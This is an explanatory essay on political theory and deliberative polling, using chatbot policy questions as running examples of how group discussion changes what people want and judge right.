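# How deliberation changes preferences and judgments about AI behavior

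## What people want from AI, what they judge right, and what discussion could change

In public deliberation on artificial intelligence (AI), organizers give ordinary people balanced information about AI systems, let them discuss it together, and then ask how those systems should behave. Governments and civic groups have long used this method for questions of public policy, and technology companies began using it around 2023. People often answer differently after the discussion than before it. They may want something different from AI, agree more about what it should do, or disagree as much as before but better understand what they disagree about.

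What people want from AI can differ from what they judge right. Without contradicting herself, a person may enjoy a chatbot's warm, chatty voice when she knows it is a machine, and still think it wrong for a company to use the same voice to make other people believe they are talking to a human.

A preference is what a person wants or would choose for herself, as in "I would like one." A judgment is her view of what an AI system ought or ought not to do, as in "It should not do that." She offers a judgment as correct for everyone concerned, and others can ask her for reasons. Both preferences and judgments depend on empirical beliefs and values. An empirical belief is a view about facts, for example that chatbots repeat biases in their training data (the text a developer uses to build the system). A value is something a person treats as important when she decides, such as honesty, privacy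 or freedom of choice.

Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, argue that a person's position on a policy depends on both her values and her beliefs. Their example is a dispute over whether to upgrade a rough road through the tropical northeast of Australia. Some people supported the upgrade because they put the local community first and believed that the road served it without harming the environment. Others put the environment first and believed that the road was damaging it, but supported the upgrade because it might reduce runoff. Evidence that an upgrade would not reduce runoff could turn the second group against it without changing the first group's position. The same can happen with opinions about chatbots. Two people may both say that a chatbot should reveal what it is, one because she values honesty regardless of the consequences, the other because he believes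 that people who mistake a chatbot for a doctor will take bad advice. A study showing that the mistake is harmless would give him a reason to reconsider, but not her.

Niemeyer and Dryzek concede that values and beliefs are hard to separate in live discussion. People tend to believe what suits their values, and new information can lead them to apply a value they had not been considering. Political scientists, including Niemeyer and Dryzek, commonly use "preference" to mean a person's ranking of policy options, which covers both wants and judgments. A reported "preference change" may therefore be a change in what people think is right.

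### The consumer and the citizen

Jean-Jacques Rousseau built the distinction between what people want and what they judge right into his theory of voting in *The Social Contract* (1762). He argues that members of an assembly who vote on a law are giving an opinion on whether it conforms to the general will, not exactly saying whether they approve of it (Standard Ebooks, *Voting*). An earlier chapter contrasts the general will, which considers only the common interest, with the "will of all", which is the sum of private wills (SparkNotes, *Whether the general will is fallible*). A University of Waterloo lecture text, *The will of all*, explains the contrast through the questions citizens ask when they vote. They ought to ask whether a measure is to the state's advantage, but in a broken society they ask whether it is to the advantage of some person or faction.

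Rousseau argued that a citizen who loses a vote learns that he was mistaken about the general will, and that if he had won, the result would have gone against his own real will. He adds that this holds only while the majority still aims at the common interest. He also had a low opinion of long debates, which he took as a sign that private interests were prevailing. His argument therefore supports the idea that voters report judgments, but it gives little support to the idea that discussion improves those judgments.

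In 1981, the philosopher Mark Sagoff drew this distinction in a critique of how environmental policy uses cost-benefit analysis, which measures how much people value a clean river or a safe workplace by what they would pay for it. *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* argues that people act as consumers to get what they want for themselves, and as citizens to do what they think is right or best for the community. Sagoff offers his own conduct as evidence. He speeds but wants the police to enforce the speed limit, and he buys drinks in disposable bottles but urges his state senator to outlaw them. He also saved fifty dollars by having a couple of traffic tickets fixed, then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. Similarly, someone may talk to a companion chatbot every night and still support a rule requiring it to prompt her to log off.

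Sagoff attended a conference in Lewiston, New York, where parents who lived near buried radioactive waste confronted state and company officials. One speaker suggested that the townspeople, given a free market and the scientific facts, would choose to live near the site. The parents wanted to know what could justify the sacrifice others were asking of them, and an estimate of their wants did not answer that question. Similarly, a company that finds users enjoy a humanlike chatbot has not learned whether it is right to hide from them that they are talking to an AI.

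In 1986, the political philosopher Joshua Cohen turned Rousseau's idea into a general account, which he called an epistemic conception of democracy ("epistemic" means concerned with knowledge). Schwartzberg (2015) quotes its elements in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*. Cohen assumes a standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice, that does not depend on how the vote comes out. On his account, votes express beliefs about which policies meet that standard rather than personal preferences. People also adjust their beliefs as they decide, partly because other people's beliefs are evidence about the right answer.

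That last element gives discussion a purpose that Rousseau did not give it. If a woman reports only that she likes humanlike chatbots, learning that forty neighbors dislike them gives her no reason to think she was wrong. But if she has reported a judgment, the disagreement of forty thoughtful people is at least a reason to reconsider it. According to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, if voters judge independently and each has a better than even chance of picking the correct one of two options, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With a 51 percent chance for each person, a majority of 10,001 voters is right about 98 percent of the time. The theorem does not apply to wants, because a want has no correct answer. Whether it applies to judgments reached through discussion is disputed. John Rawls, as Schwartzberg recounts, objected that people who have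 deliberated together no longer judge independently, while David Estlund replied that deliberation, and even some deference to opinion leaders, need not do harm.

### Whether "should" only means "I want"

One objection to separating judgments from preferences is that a woman who says chatbots should identify themselves may only be reporting that she wants them to. Sagoff thinks cost-benefit analysts assume this when they treat "this is right" as equivalent to "I want this". In *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund links the assumption to noncognitivism, the position that moral judgments are neither true nor false and instead express emotions or recommend actions. He notes that the received view of voting likewise treats a vote as an expression of preference. He also sees a political motive for denying that there are correct answers about the common good. If there were, some people might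 know them better than others and claim the right to rule. Denying that such answers exist removes this danger, but Estlund thinks it makes the case for democracy depend on a permanently controversial doctrine.

Sagoff's examples do not defeat the objection. A man who speeds and wants the police to stop speeders may have two conflicting wants, one for himself and one for his town. Judgments differ from wants in how they can be criticized. Nobody knows better than the woman what she wants, so it makes little sense to tell her she is wrong about it. But if she claims that a hidden chatbot wrongs its users, others can point to a case she overlooked or an inconsistency with something else she believes, and she owes them an answer or a revision.

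Sagoff also argues from the analysts' own practice. They defend with reasons their claim that policy ought to be efficient, and they never ask economists how much they would pay to see it adopted. They therefore already treat one "ought" as more than a want, and they need some ground for not treating everyone else's the same way. This is a good argument against the analysts, but a thoroughgoing noncognitivist can reply that the economists' "ought" expresses a want too.

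The distinction between preferences and judgments can hold even if there are no moral facts. Sagoff does think that value judgments are correct or mistaken much as arithmetic is, and remarks that no amount of willingness to pay will make three the square root of six. But Jürgen Habermas, whose work inspired much of the theory of deliberation, holds that moral claims are not true or false as descriptions are, though their claim to validity is "analogous to truth claims" (quoted by Estlund). Schwartzberg defends "judgment democracy", in which votes still express judgments although no independent standard of correctness exists. On the latter two views, a speaker makes a judgment if she addresses her claim to others and accepts that reasons can count for or against it.

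None of this shows whether a particular respondent who marked 8 on a questionnaire was expressing a want or a judgment. The best evidence comes from asking her separately what she wants and what she thinks is right, asking for her reasons, and checking whether she keeps to her judgment when it goes against her own interests. If her answer changes when she learns new facts, that is weaker evidence of a judgment, because facts change wants too. For example, a man who learns that a chatbot stores his conversations may stop wanting to use it without having any view about what the company should do.

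### How a deliberative poll works

Much of the evidence on discussion and opinion comes from deliberative polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), their purpose is to learn what a small-scale version of the public would think about an issue, given the time and resources to consider it properly.

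The organizers draw a random sample that resembles the population, and its members fill in a questionnaire about specific proposals. They then receive briefing materials vetted for balance. For a forum on chatbots that Meta held with the Stanford lab in October 2023, these ran to 50 pages and covered how chatbots work and the topics for discussion, according to Democracy Technologies, a publication that Meta invited to observe. Participants next discuss the proposals in small groups, which had about 8 to 12 members in Meta's forum. A moderator normally guides the discussion, but Meta's forum used software that limited speakers to 45 seconds each and prompted quiet participants to contribute. The groups then put questions to a panel of experts who represent competing views. At Meta's event, six experts answered the questions that the groups had voted for. Finally, everyone fills in the questionnaire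 again. The result of the poll is the change between the two sets of individual answers, and the organizers do not ask the group for a joint verdict.

The stages of deliberation may well affect different things. Briefing papers and experts mainly supply facts, which affect empirical beliefs, while other participants share experiences and values that a person had not considered. But organizers who measure opinion only at the start and the end cannot tell which stage caused any change.

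An exchange at Meta's forum shows how people mix wants, beliefs and judgments in discussion. The proposal was that informed users should be free to use chatbots as they like, including for romantic relationships. One participant had no problem with this as long as users were informed. Another found the idea creepy, then added on reflection that it could be a less harmful alternative to prostitution. "Creepy" expresses an aversion, which is close to a preference. The remark about prostitution combines an empirical belief about harm with a concern for reducing it, and supports a judgment about the proposal. If that participant later gave the proposal a higher score, they might still have found it just as creepy.

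### Three possible effects and the patterns they leave

Preference change means that people come to want something different. For example, someone who disliked humanlike chatbots might want one after trying it or hearing why others enjoy them. Convergence of judgments means that people's views about what AI should do become more similar. In clarified disagreement, people still differ, but they agree more on what the issue is and can connect their positions to reasons. Meta-consensus is agreement about which values, beliefs or options deserve consideration, without agreement on the decision.

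An invented example shows what each effect would look like in data. Five people rate from 0 to 10 how much they would like a humanlike chatbot, and how acceptable it is for a chatbot to seem human when nobody has told the user that it is a chatbot. Before discussion, the ratings on both questions are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, with a mean of 5. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Here that average is 4, so the standard deviation is 2.

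| Pattern | Five ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation of reasons with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.0 | about 0 |
| Uniform shift | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 7 | 2.0 | may or may not change |
| Convergence | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.6 | may or may not change |
| Clarified disagreement | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.0 | close to 1 |

The uniform shift is the clearest form of preference change when it appears on the question about liking. On the question about acceptability, the same numbers would mean that everyone had become more permissive but still disagreed as much as before. The three effects do not cover this case, in which judgments change without converging.

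Acceptability ratings don't show whether discussion has clarified a disagreement, so researchers have to measure reasons too. Suppose each of the five also rates the claim "mistaking a chatbot for a person harms nobody". Before discussion their ratings, in the same order, are 6, 3, 8, 2 and 6. These have almost no correlation with how acceptable each person finds an undisclosed chatbot (−0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1). Afterwards the ratings are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, and the correlation is 0.96. The people who see no harm are now the ones who find the practice acceptable, and each of the five can see what would have to change for an opponent to agree with them.

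Because real issues involve many reasons at once, Niemeyer and Dryzek compare participants in pairs and test whether two people with similar values and beliefs also rank the options similarly. The later Deliberative Reason Index uses the same approach.

The average alone doesn't show how a discussion changed people's views. In the example, an unchanged mean of 5 fits convergence, clarified disagreement, or a discussion that did nothing. A mean that rises to 7 fits the uniform shift, but it also fits scores of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, where everyone has gathered around a new center, and 2, 5, 8, 10 and 10, where the scores have spread out and the standard deviation has grown to about 3.1. Individual movement can also cancel out in the average. In the convergence row, the five people moved by 1.2 points on average, but the moves up exactly offset the moves down.

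Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans hold text conversations with one of six large language models. Most participants discussed one of 12 policy topics from earlier deliberative polls, six of them about chatbots, and gave their views on specific proposals before and after. Across 65 proposals, the average changes in opinion tended to match those in the polls, but the spread of opinion changed in the opposite direction. The standard deviation had fallen by 0.13 in the polls, whereas after the AI conversations it rose by 0.11 on questions about American politics and by 0.10 on questions about chatbots. Comparing only the averages would therefore have suggested that a conversation with an AI and a weekend of group discussion affect opinion in much the same way.

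The spread of answers can shrink even when people's views have not converged. If the five people in the example each wanted to move up by 3 points, the one who started at 8 could go no higher than 10, and the standard deviation would fall from 2 to 1.7 just because the scale ends there. Even when views do converge, a smaller spread doesn't show why. People may have heard a good argument, or they may have been reluctant to stand out in the group.

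### Allowing for what would have happened anyway

Opinions also move without any deliberation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that participants' average support for making chatbots identify themselves rises from 5.0 to 6.5 between the two questionnaires. In the same weeks a scandal about a chatbot that posed as a nurse fills the news. A control group, whose members fill in both questionnaires but do not deliberate, moves from 5.1 to 5.6. The difference-in-differences is the participants' change minus the control group's change:

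(6.5 − 5.0) − (5.6 − 5.1) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0

One point of the rise is then the estimated effect of deliberation, and the other half point is what the news, or simply answering the questions, would have produced anyway. The groups can start from different levels, but this estimate assumes that they would have changed by the same amount had nobody deliberated. That assumption fails if, say, people who agreed to give up a weekend follow the news more closely than those who stayed at home. Randomly assigning people to the two groups is the best protection against this.

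The same subtraction can measure how deliberation changes the spread of answers. If the standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 1.5 among participants and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the control group, deliberation accounts for a fall of 0.3. The subtraction also works for the match between reasons and positions, provided the control group has answered the questions about reasons. But it isolates deliberation's effect only on what the question measured. If some people read a badly worded item as "would you like" and others read it as "should", a difference-in-differences of 1.0 on that item still mixes wants and judgments.

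Half of the topics in Hewitt and colleagues' study concerned chatbots, and merely talking to a chatbot might change a person's opinion of chatbots. They therefore randomly assigned a quarter of their participants to a control group that chatted with the same models about travel. The rise in standard deviation after the policy conversations was statistically significant on its own, but it fell short of the usual threshold when compared with the travel group. If the policy conversations had no effect of their own on spread, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about 7 times in 100.

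## What theory predicts discussion will do

Political theorists have given reasons to expect discussion to change people's preferences, bring their judgments closer together and clarify their disagreements. Social psychologists have given reasons to expect it to move a group further in the direction it already leaned.

### Why arguing in public might change what people want

A man who wants a romantic chatbot can tell his friends that he would enjoy one. At a public forum on what chatbots may do, that is a poor argument, because his enjoyment gives the others no reason to agree with him. He will do better to argue that informed adults should be free to decide such things for themselves.

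The social theorist Jon Elster analyzes this pressure in *The Market and the Forum* (1986). He starts from a distinction much like Sagoff's, but bases it on who is affected. Other people have no grounds to object to what a shopper buys for himself, but they may object to a citizen's choice of policy if it rests on selfishness or spite. Social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine individual rankings into a group decision, takes those rankings as given. Elster contrasts this with a view he attributes, in what he calls a somewhat stylized form, to Jürgen Habermas, that public debate should change the rankings before anyone combines them.

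The argument has two premises. The first is that people debating the common good in public cannot defend a policy just by saying that it benefits them. This constraint changes only what they say. The second is that people who keep appealing to the common good eventually come to care about it, much as Blaise Pascal thought that a person who goes through the motions of faith ends up believing. The man at the forum would come to care about other adults' freedom, including their freedom to use chatbots he finds ridiculous.

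Elster is uneasy about one explanation of the second premise, that people come to mean what they say because they find a mismatch between the two uncomfortable. A preference acquired that way does not come from reflection. He would rather credit "the power of reason to break down prejudice and selfishness", though this is more a hope than an explanation of how preferences change.

He also doubts that public argument removes selfishness at all. Many policies would serve the common good, and each brings an extra benefit to some group. That group tends to sincerely adopt a theory on which only its preferred policy works. Elster's example is the economic theories behind the early Reagan administration. An employee of a company that sells companion chatbots might similarly come to believe that only unrestricted chatbots can relieve loneliness. The need to argue in public would then have changed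 the employee's empirical beliefs without changing his interests.

### Why shared reasons might bring judgments together

In Elster's stylized version of Habermas, rational discussion would tend to make everyone's preferences the same, so a vote would be unnecessary. The texts people usually cite for this idea claim less. Cohen wrote in 1989 that outcomes are democratically legitimate only if they "could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals". A decision can pass this test even if the participants never agreed. Curato, Dryzek and colleagues write in *Twelve Key Findings in Deliberative Democracy Research* that deliberative democrats have rarely endorsed consensus as an aim for real decisions.

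The epistemic democrats offer a better basis for a prediction. If a question has better and worse answers, and each person knows something that bears on it, people who pool what they know should move toward the same answer. Suppose three people at a forum consider whether users follow harmful medical advice more often when nobody tells them that the adviser is a chatbot. All three would start at even odds, but each has come across one piece of evidence. The first person's evidence doubles the odds that users do, to 2 to 1, so she thinks it 67 percent likely. The second person's triples them, to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. The third person's halves them, to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. When they share their evidence, the combined odds are

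2 × 3 × ½ = 3 to 1

All three now think it 75 percent likely, which is higher than their average of 58 percent before the discussion. This works only if the pieces of evidence are independent and the three trust one another's reports.

They now share an empirical belief, but their judgments may still differ. Someone who gives great weight to a company's freedom may want to see 95 percent before he supports a rule. Judgments will converge completely only if discussion can also settle how much each value should count, and Elster asks whether there might be several ultimate values with no way to decide between them. He adds that discussions run out of time anyway, so people have to vote. Even the epistemic model in *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy* (Perote-Peña and Piggins, 2013) includes a vote. Participants revise their judgments through debate, and a voting rule combines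 whatever judgments remain.

People can also come to agree for a bad reason, when their real views change because they see which way the majority is going. This is why Elster would have more confidence in a democratic decision if a minority had voted against it than if it was unanimous. A secret ballot stops people from hiding their real views, but neither it nor the private questionnaires of a deliberative poll can stop those views from changing in this way.

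### Agreement about what the disagreement is

John Stuart Mill thought that people learn the basis of their own positions only by encountering disagreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, explain in more detail what discussion can achieve while people still disagree. They separate agreement on values, on beliefs and on the preferred policy. For each, they distinguish ordinary consensus, in which people hold the same view, from meta-consensus, in which they accept the terms of the dispute.

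| Kind | Ordinary consensus | Meta-consensus | Invented example of meta-consensus on romantic chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative | The same values should come first | The disputed values are legitimate | One person puts users' freedom first and another their protection from dependence, and each accepts that the other's value matters |
| Epistemic | A policy will have certain effects | The disputed beliefs are reasonable to hold and relevant | One thinks chatbots relieve loneliness and another thinks they deepen it, and both accept that the evidence allows either view |
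| Preference | One policy is best | The choice has a certain range or structure | They want different rules, but agree which rules are acceptable options and that the rules differ in how much they let users do |

People can have one kind of agreement without another. Two people who support the same rule for opposite reasons have only a preference consensus. Two people may also vote against each other even though they both value protecting users and respect each other's reading of the evidence.

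Normative meta-consensus is hardest to imagine when people's values threaten each other. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe such a case, drawn from other researchers' reports. In Colorado, 60 to 70 people met, at first monthly and then weekly, to advise the state government on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to continue until the group treated AIDS as a public health issue instead of a moral one, while the fundamentalists saw it as entirely moral. Both sides wanted to reduce suffering and death, but this shared goal did not end the impasse. They made progress once each side realized that it would not change the other's values. Their written agreement accepted that prevention methods had to suit a range of moral perspectives. It led to moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for the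 gay community, though one side or the other still objected to each measure. The fundamentalists accepted that the activists' values counted in this decision, but they did not come to respect how the activists lived, and they still believed that the state should deny gay people legal protection.

Dryzek and Niemeyer give two reasons to expect meta-consensus more often than ordinary consensus. One is that people can reach it without giving up their first choices. The other is that psychologists have found that most people already recognize the same basic values and differ mainly in how they rank them. Discussion may therefore only need to uncover an agreement that partisans have obscured by portraying their opponents' values as illegitimate.

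But any meta-consensus also excludes something, as Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge. They would not want one that included Nazi values or crackpot science, and they think both its content and the way people reached it need scrutiny. The political theorist Iris Marion Young warned that appeals to the common good often serve the more powerful and push other people's concerns aside. A forum with no heavy users of companion chatbots might easily agree that the issue is dependence, and so leave out what those users value about the chatbots.

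### How discussion could prevent a majority cycle

Christian List observes in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (2017) that formal theorists of democracy have studied how to combine people's opinions more than how people discuss them. David Miller, and later List and John Dryzek, connected the two topics through a problem with majority voting.

Suppose three people must choose a rule for chatbots. Rule A allows only companionship, rule B also allows romance if the user is informed, and rule C allows anything legal. Anna ranks them ABC, from best to worst. Ben ranks them BCA. Carla ranks them CAB. She would rather ban romance than allow it with a warning, because she thinks warnings do harm by letting companies avoid responsibility with a notice that nobody reads. They vote on two rules at a time.

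| Vote | Carla ranks CAB | Carla ranks CBA |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 2–1 | B wins 2–1 |
| B against C | B wins 2–1 | B wins 2–1 |
| A against C | C wins 2–1 | C wins 2–1 |

With Carla's first ranking, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a majority cycle like this, every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the group votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, it gets C. Starting with B against C gives A, and starting with A against C gives B. The political scientist William Riker concluded from such results that elections cannot reveal a stable will of the people.

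Now suppose the discussion persuades Carla that warnings do some good. She still wants the most freedom, but she now prefers romance with a warning to no romance, so her ranking becomes CBA. B then beats both A and C, although Anna still ranks A first, Ben B and Carla C. Carla's ranking changed because she came to believe something new about warnings, while what she wants stayed the same.

The new rankings are single-peaked, meaning that when the rules are ordered from least to most freedom (A, B, C), each person likes a rule less the further it lies from their favorite in either direction. Ben may rank A and C either way, because they lie on opposite sides of his favorite. With three options, this requires only that nobody ranks the middle one last, as Carla originally did. The economist Duncan Black proved that single-peaked rankings always produce a majority winner. With an odd number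 of voters, the winner is the favorite of the voter whose first choice is in the middle, which here is Ben's choice, B.

Miller, Dryzek and List argued that discussion tends to make rankings single-peaked. Curato and colleagues consider this proven, while the main empirical test, List, Luskin and colleagues' *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, found that rankings were closer to single-peaked after deliberative polls.

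### What people would have to agree on

List and Dryzek explain the effect by what List calls meta-agreement, in which people agree about what a choice is a choice between. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, restate the hypothesis in three steps:

1. Discussion leads people to see the issue in terms of one dimension, such as how much freedom a rule gives users.
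2. They agree where each option lies on it, here A, then B, then C.
3. Each picks a favorite point on the dimension and ranks the other options by how far they lie from it.

The first step concerns values, the second facts and the third rationality. The first step is expected to work because people who must justify their rankings to others will look for terms the others can accept, and few terms qualify. If all three steps succeed, the rankings are single-peaked. List and Dryzek think single-peaked rankings are easier to reach than full agreement and leave more room for diversity, because participants can still want opposite things.

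Ottonelli and Porello dispute both claims, starting with the words people use in debate. "Freedom" is a term of praise, so Anna will defend rule A as the option that protects users most, not as the least free one. Anna and Carla share one dimension only if they agree that more freedom always means less protection, and vice versa. Ben may reject that, because he thinks an informed user is both freer and safer. And if everyone had cared only about freedom, they would all have agreed on rule C.

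The second step requires everyone to agree on the relevant facts about every rule. Suppose Ben suspects that rule A would drive people to unregulated chatbots and so protect users less than rule B would. He and Anna can both want to protect users and still rank the rules differently. Ottonelli and Porello point out that much political debate is likewise about which means serve an end that everyone accepts.

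Ottonelli and Porello also argue that meta-agreement leaves less room for diversity than its supporters claim. People disagree about what words such as "equality" mean as well as about which policy to adopt. Meta-agreement removes the deeper disagreement about meaning, whereas people who agree only on a policy can each keep their own reasons. Meta-agreement also makes anyone whose ranking does not fit the agreed dimension look irrational. If the group had settled on freedom as the dimension, Carla's original ranking would count as a failure of reason, even though she may never have accepted that the choice was about freedom. Dryzek and Niemeyer would let the group treat its dimension as provisional and open to challenge. Ottonelli and Porello reply that a group needs room for its members to hold different worldviews at the same time.

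Their criticism of the explanation is persuasive, but the result still holds. Carla's move to CBA ended the cycle whatever her reason, and she did not have to agree with Anna about what freedom means. So single-peaked rankings are easier to achieve than meta-agreement, and finding them after a discussion does not show that people now see the issue in the same way. The criticism is also weaker against normative meta-consensus, which requires people to accept several values as legitimate but not to place everything on a single line.

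### When people give way only a little

Other critics question whether discussion prevents cycles at all. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated discussions on a computer and found that when participants are strongly biased toward their own opinions, discussion tends to create incoherent group rankings. This happened whether or not they reached a meta-agreement.

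In the model, people take turns to announce their rankings, and the listeners adjust theirs. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives the rule. Each listener adopts the ranking r that makes this quantity smallest:

√( b × d(own, r)² + (1 − b) × d(announced, r)² )

Here b is the listener's bias toward her own opinion, from 0 to 1, and d is the distance between two rankings. One way to measure d is to count the pairs of options that appear in opposite orders in the two rankings.

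A cycle can arise when Anna, Ben and Carla start with the single-peaked rankings ABC, BCA and CBA, respectively. Everyone has a bias of 0.8, and Anna speaks first. Carla disagrees with her on all three pairs. If Carla doesn't move, the sum under the square root is 0.2 × 3² = 1.8. If she concedes one pair, it is 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6, which is smaller, so she concedes one. Conceding that B is better than C gives the same sum as conceding that A is better than B. If she concedes the second, her ranking becomes CAB, and the three rankings again produce a cycle.

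The cycle also lasts. Each person now disagrees with each of the others on two pairs, so not moving gives 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 and giving way on one pair gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Nobody moves again, because not moving gives the smaller sum. With a bias of 0.6, the same two sums are 1.6 and 1, so people would keep giving way and the cycle would break up.

Sahrani repeated the simulations and found no cycles at the end of discussion when the bias was below 0.73. Between 0.73 and 0.85, with distance measured in this way, even groups that began without a cycle could end up with one. So partial concessions can leave a group worse off than no concessions. But the simulated people exchange rankings and not reasons, as Sahrani notes. When the real Carla hears that warnings work, she changes her mind about warnings but has no reason to move A above B. The simulations therefore show what may happen when people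 make concessions without being convinced.

Sahrani built a second model in which people form views about the issue as well as the options. He adapted a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's, giving more weight to people they trust. In Sahrani's version, simulated people average both their opinions on policies and their estimates of where each candidate stands. He took their starting opinions from 247 participants in America in One Room, a US deliberative poll, and had them rank simulated candidates. Cycles became rarer and the rankings came closer to being single-peaked.

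This gives the meta-agreement hypothesis only weak support. Repeated averaging makes people more alike whatever they are averaging. After the first few steps, the simulated rankings also became more orderly than those Sahrani derived from the participants' real opinions after the poll. A person's opinion before the poll predicted their final opinion better than the model did. Sahrani concludes that the model is a bad approximation of human deliberation and that it conflicts with a finding in social psychology that small extreme groups tend to become more extreme.

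### Why a group may become more extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls that finding the "law of group polarization". If the members of a group range from moderate to extreme on one side of an issue, discussion will move their average position closer to the extreme. Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms for this shift.

One explanation, persuasive arguments, is that a group that leans one way knows more arguments for that side, so each member hears some that are new to her. The arithmetic is the same as in the medical advice example. Suppose this time that all three people have evidence that doubles the odds of harm from even odds, so each thinks harm is 67 percent likely. When they share their evidence, the combined odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 percent, and all three become more confident than before. They are right to be more confident if they have three separate pieces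 of evidence and nobody outside the room has better evidence on the other side, but not if they all read the same article and counted it three times.

The other mechanism is social comparison, which requires no arguments. People like to think they hold the values their group admires at least as strongly as other members do. In a group that admires caution about AI, a man who rates undisclosed chatbots 3 out of 10 for acceptability may consider himself strict. When he learns that the others gave them 2 or 3, he sees that he is no stricter than average and lowers his rating to 1.

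The members of a polarizing group may well move closer together, although in everyday speech polarization means that people move apart. Suppose three people in one room rate undisclosed chatbots 6, 7 and 8 before discussion and 8, 8 and 9 afterwards, while three in another room go from 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 2 and 2. The standard deviation falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in each room but rises from 2.2 to 3.4 across all six people. Someone who observed only one room would report convergence and miss that the participants as a whole had divided into two camps.

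Curato and colleagues give three reasons why deliberation can avoid this polarization. First, organizers can put people from different sides in the same group, and James Fishkin says random selection does this in his polls. Second, the structure of the discussion matters. In a Finnish experiment by Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues, people hostile to immigration became more tolerant on average after a discussion with a facilitator and standard deliberative rules, while a similar group that talked without them became more extreme. Third, what Sunstein calls polarization may sometimes be people clarifying their views, as when members of an oppressed group work out together what they think before they face everyone else.

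Random selection produces groups with mixed views only where the public itself is divided. If most people already believe that chatbots should identify themselves, most members of a random sample will believe it too, as will most members of most of its small groups. If support then rose after discussion, either group polarization or a good argument for disclosure could explain the rise.

### What each theory implies for wants and for judgments

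If only Elster's first premise is true, a man who wants a romantic chatbot will still want one after public argument, but he will no longer give that desire as a reason for a rule. He will have begun to answer as a citizen instead of as a consumer. His desire will change only if the second premise is also true.

Like Condorcet's theorem, the epistemic argument applies to judgments and empirical beliefs but not to tastes, except where a taste depends on a false belief. If participants' tastes became as similar as their judgments after a forum, conformity would be a more plausible explanation for the change in tastes than shared reasons.

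Dryzek and Niemeyer's account does not require preferences or judgments to change. Anna can still dislike romantic chatbots and think them wrong, as long as she accepts that Carla's concern for freedom is a legitimate reason for a different rule. Single-peakedness does not depend on whether a ranking expresses preferences or judgments. Carla's ranking, CBA, could list the chatbots she would like to use or the rules she thinks right, and it ends the cycle in both cases.

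Group polarization can affect both preferences and judgments, though probably by different routes. New arguments should matter most for beliefs and judgments, where people expect reasons. Experiments that compare types of question can test this. Social comparison can affect anything a group admires, including a taste. In a group of technology enthusiasts, people may come to want a humanlike chatbot, or at least say they do, without hearing any argument for one.

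## Deliberative polls on public policy

Organizers had been running deliberative polls for almost thirty years before anyone held one about chatbots. Participants considered questions such as how to supply Texas with electricity and whether Australia should become a republic, and they often changed their minds. List and colleagues examined thirteen issues from these polls. On eight of them, the option that would beat every other in majority votes changed after deliberation.

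Such changes do not always occur, and some are small. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, cite a study in which discussion barely affected attitudes to gay rights. They also cite the political scientist Martin Gilens, who argues that opinion moves little in deliberative polls given how intense the experience is. But Myers and Mendelberg warn against reading too much into the amount of change. Manipulation also changes opinions, and people whose opinions stay the same may have learned new reasons why they were right. To tell which effect dominates, researchers have to look at the form a change takes.

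### How many people fit one ordering

Theorists expected discussion to make rankings single-peaked, which rules out majority cycles. In a sample of hundreds, somebody always ranks the options in an unusual way, so List and colleagues measure how close the rankings come. They try every way of lining up the options, find the line-up that fits the most people, and divide that number of people (m) by the size of the sample (n):

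S = m / n

Anna, Ben and Carla's original rankings of the chatbot rules (ABC, BCA and CAB) have a score S of 2/3, because a line-up can fit two of them but not all three. When Carla switches to CBA, all three rankings fit the line-up A, B, C, and S rises to 1. With three options and no ties, the lowest possible S is 2/3. It is 1/3 with four options and 2/15 with five, so scores for issues with different numbers of options are not directly comparable.

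The thirteen issues come from nine polls. Texas electric utilities commissioned six. Each of the six had about 200 participants, who ranked ways of meeting demand, such as conservation, wind or solar power, and fossil fuels. In three of them, participants also ranked goals such as low cost and environmental quality. The other three polls covered the Australian head of state (343 participants), the British monarchy (258), and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut (132). List and colleagues expected S to rise most on issues that people had rarely discussed before.

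| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average S before | Average S after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Electricity policies (six polls), sharing local tax revenue | 0.49 | 0.63 | +0.14 |
| Some | Electricity goals (three polls) | 0.31 | 0.42 | +0.12 |
| Much | New Haven airport, Australian head of state, British monarchy | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.01 |

List and colleagues used their own judgment to sort the issues by attention, although participants did know most at the start about the high-attention issues. Those three issues also had only three options each, which left S less room to rise. The pattern remains when List and colleagues allow for this by dividing each rise by the room available.

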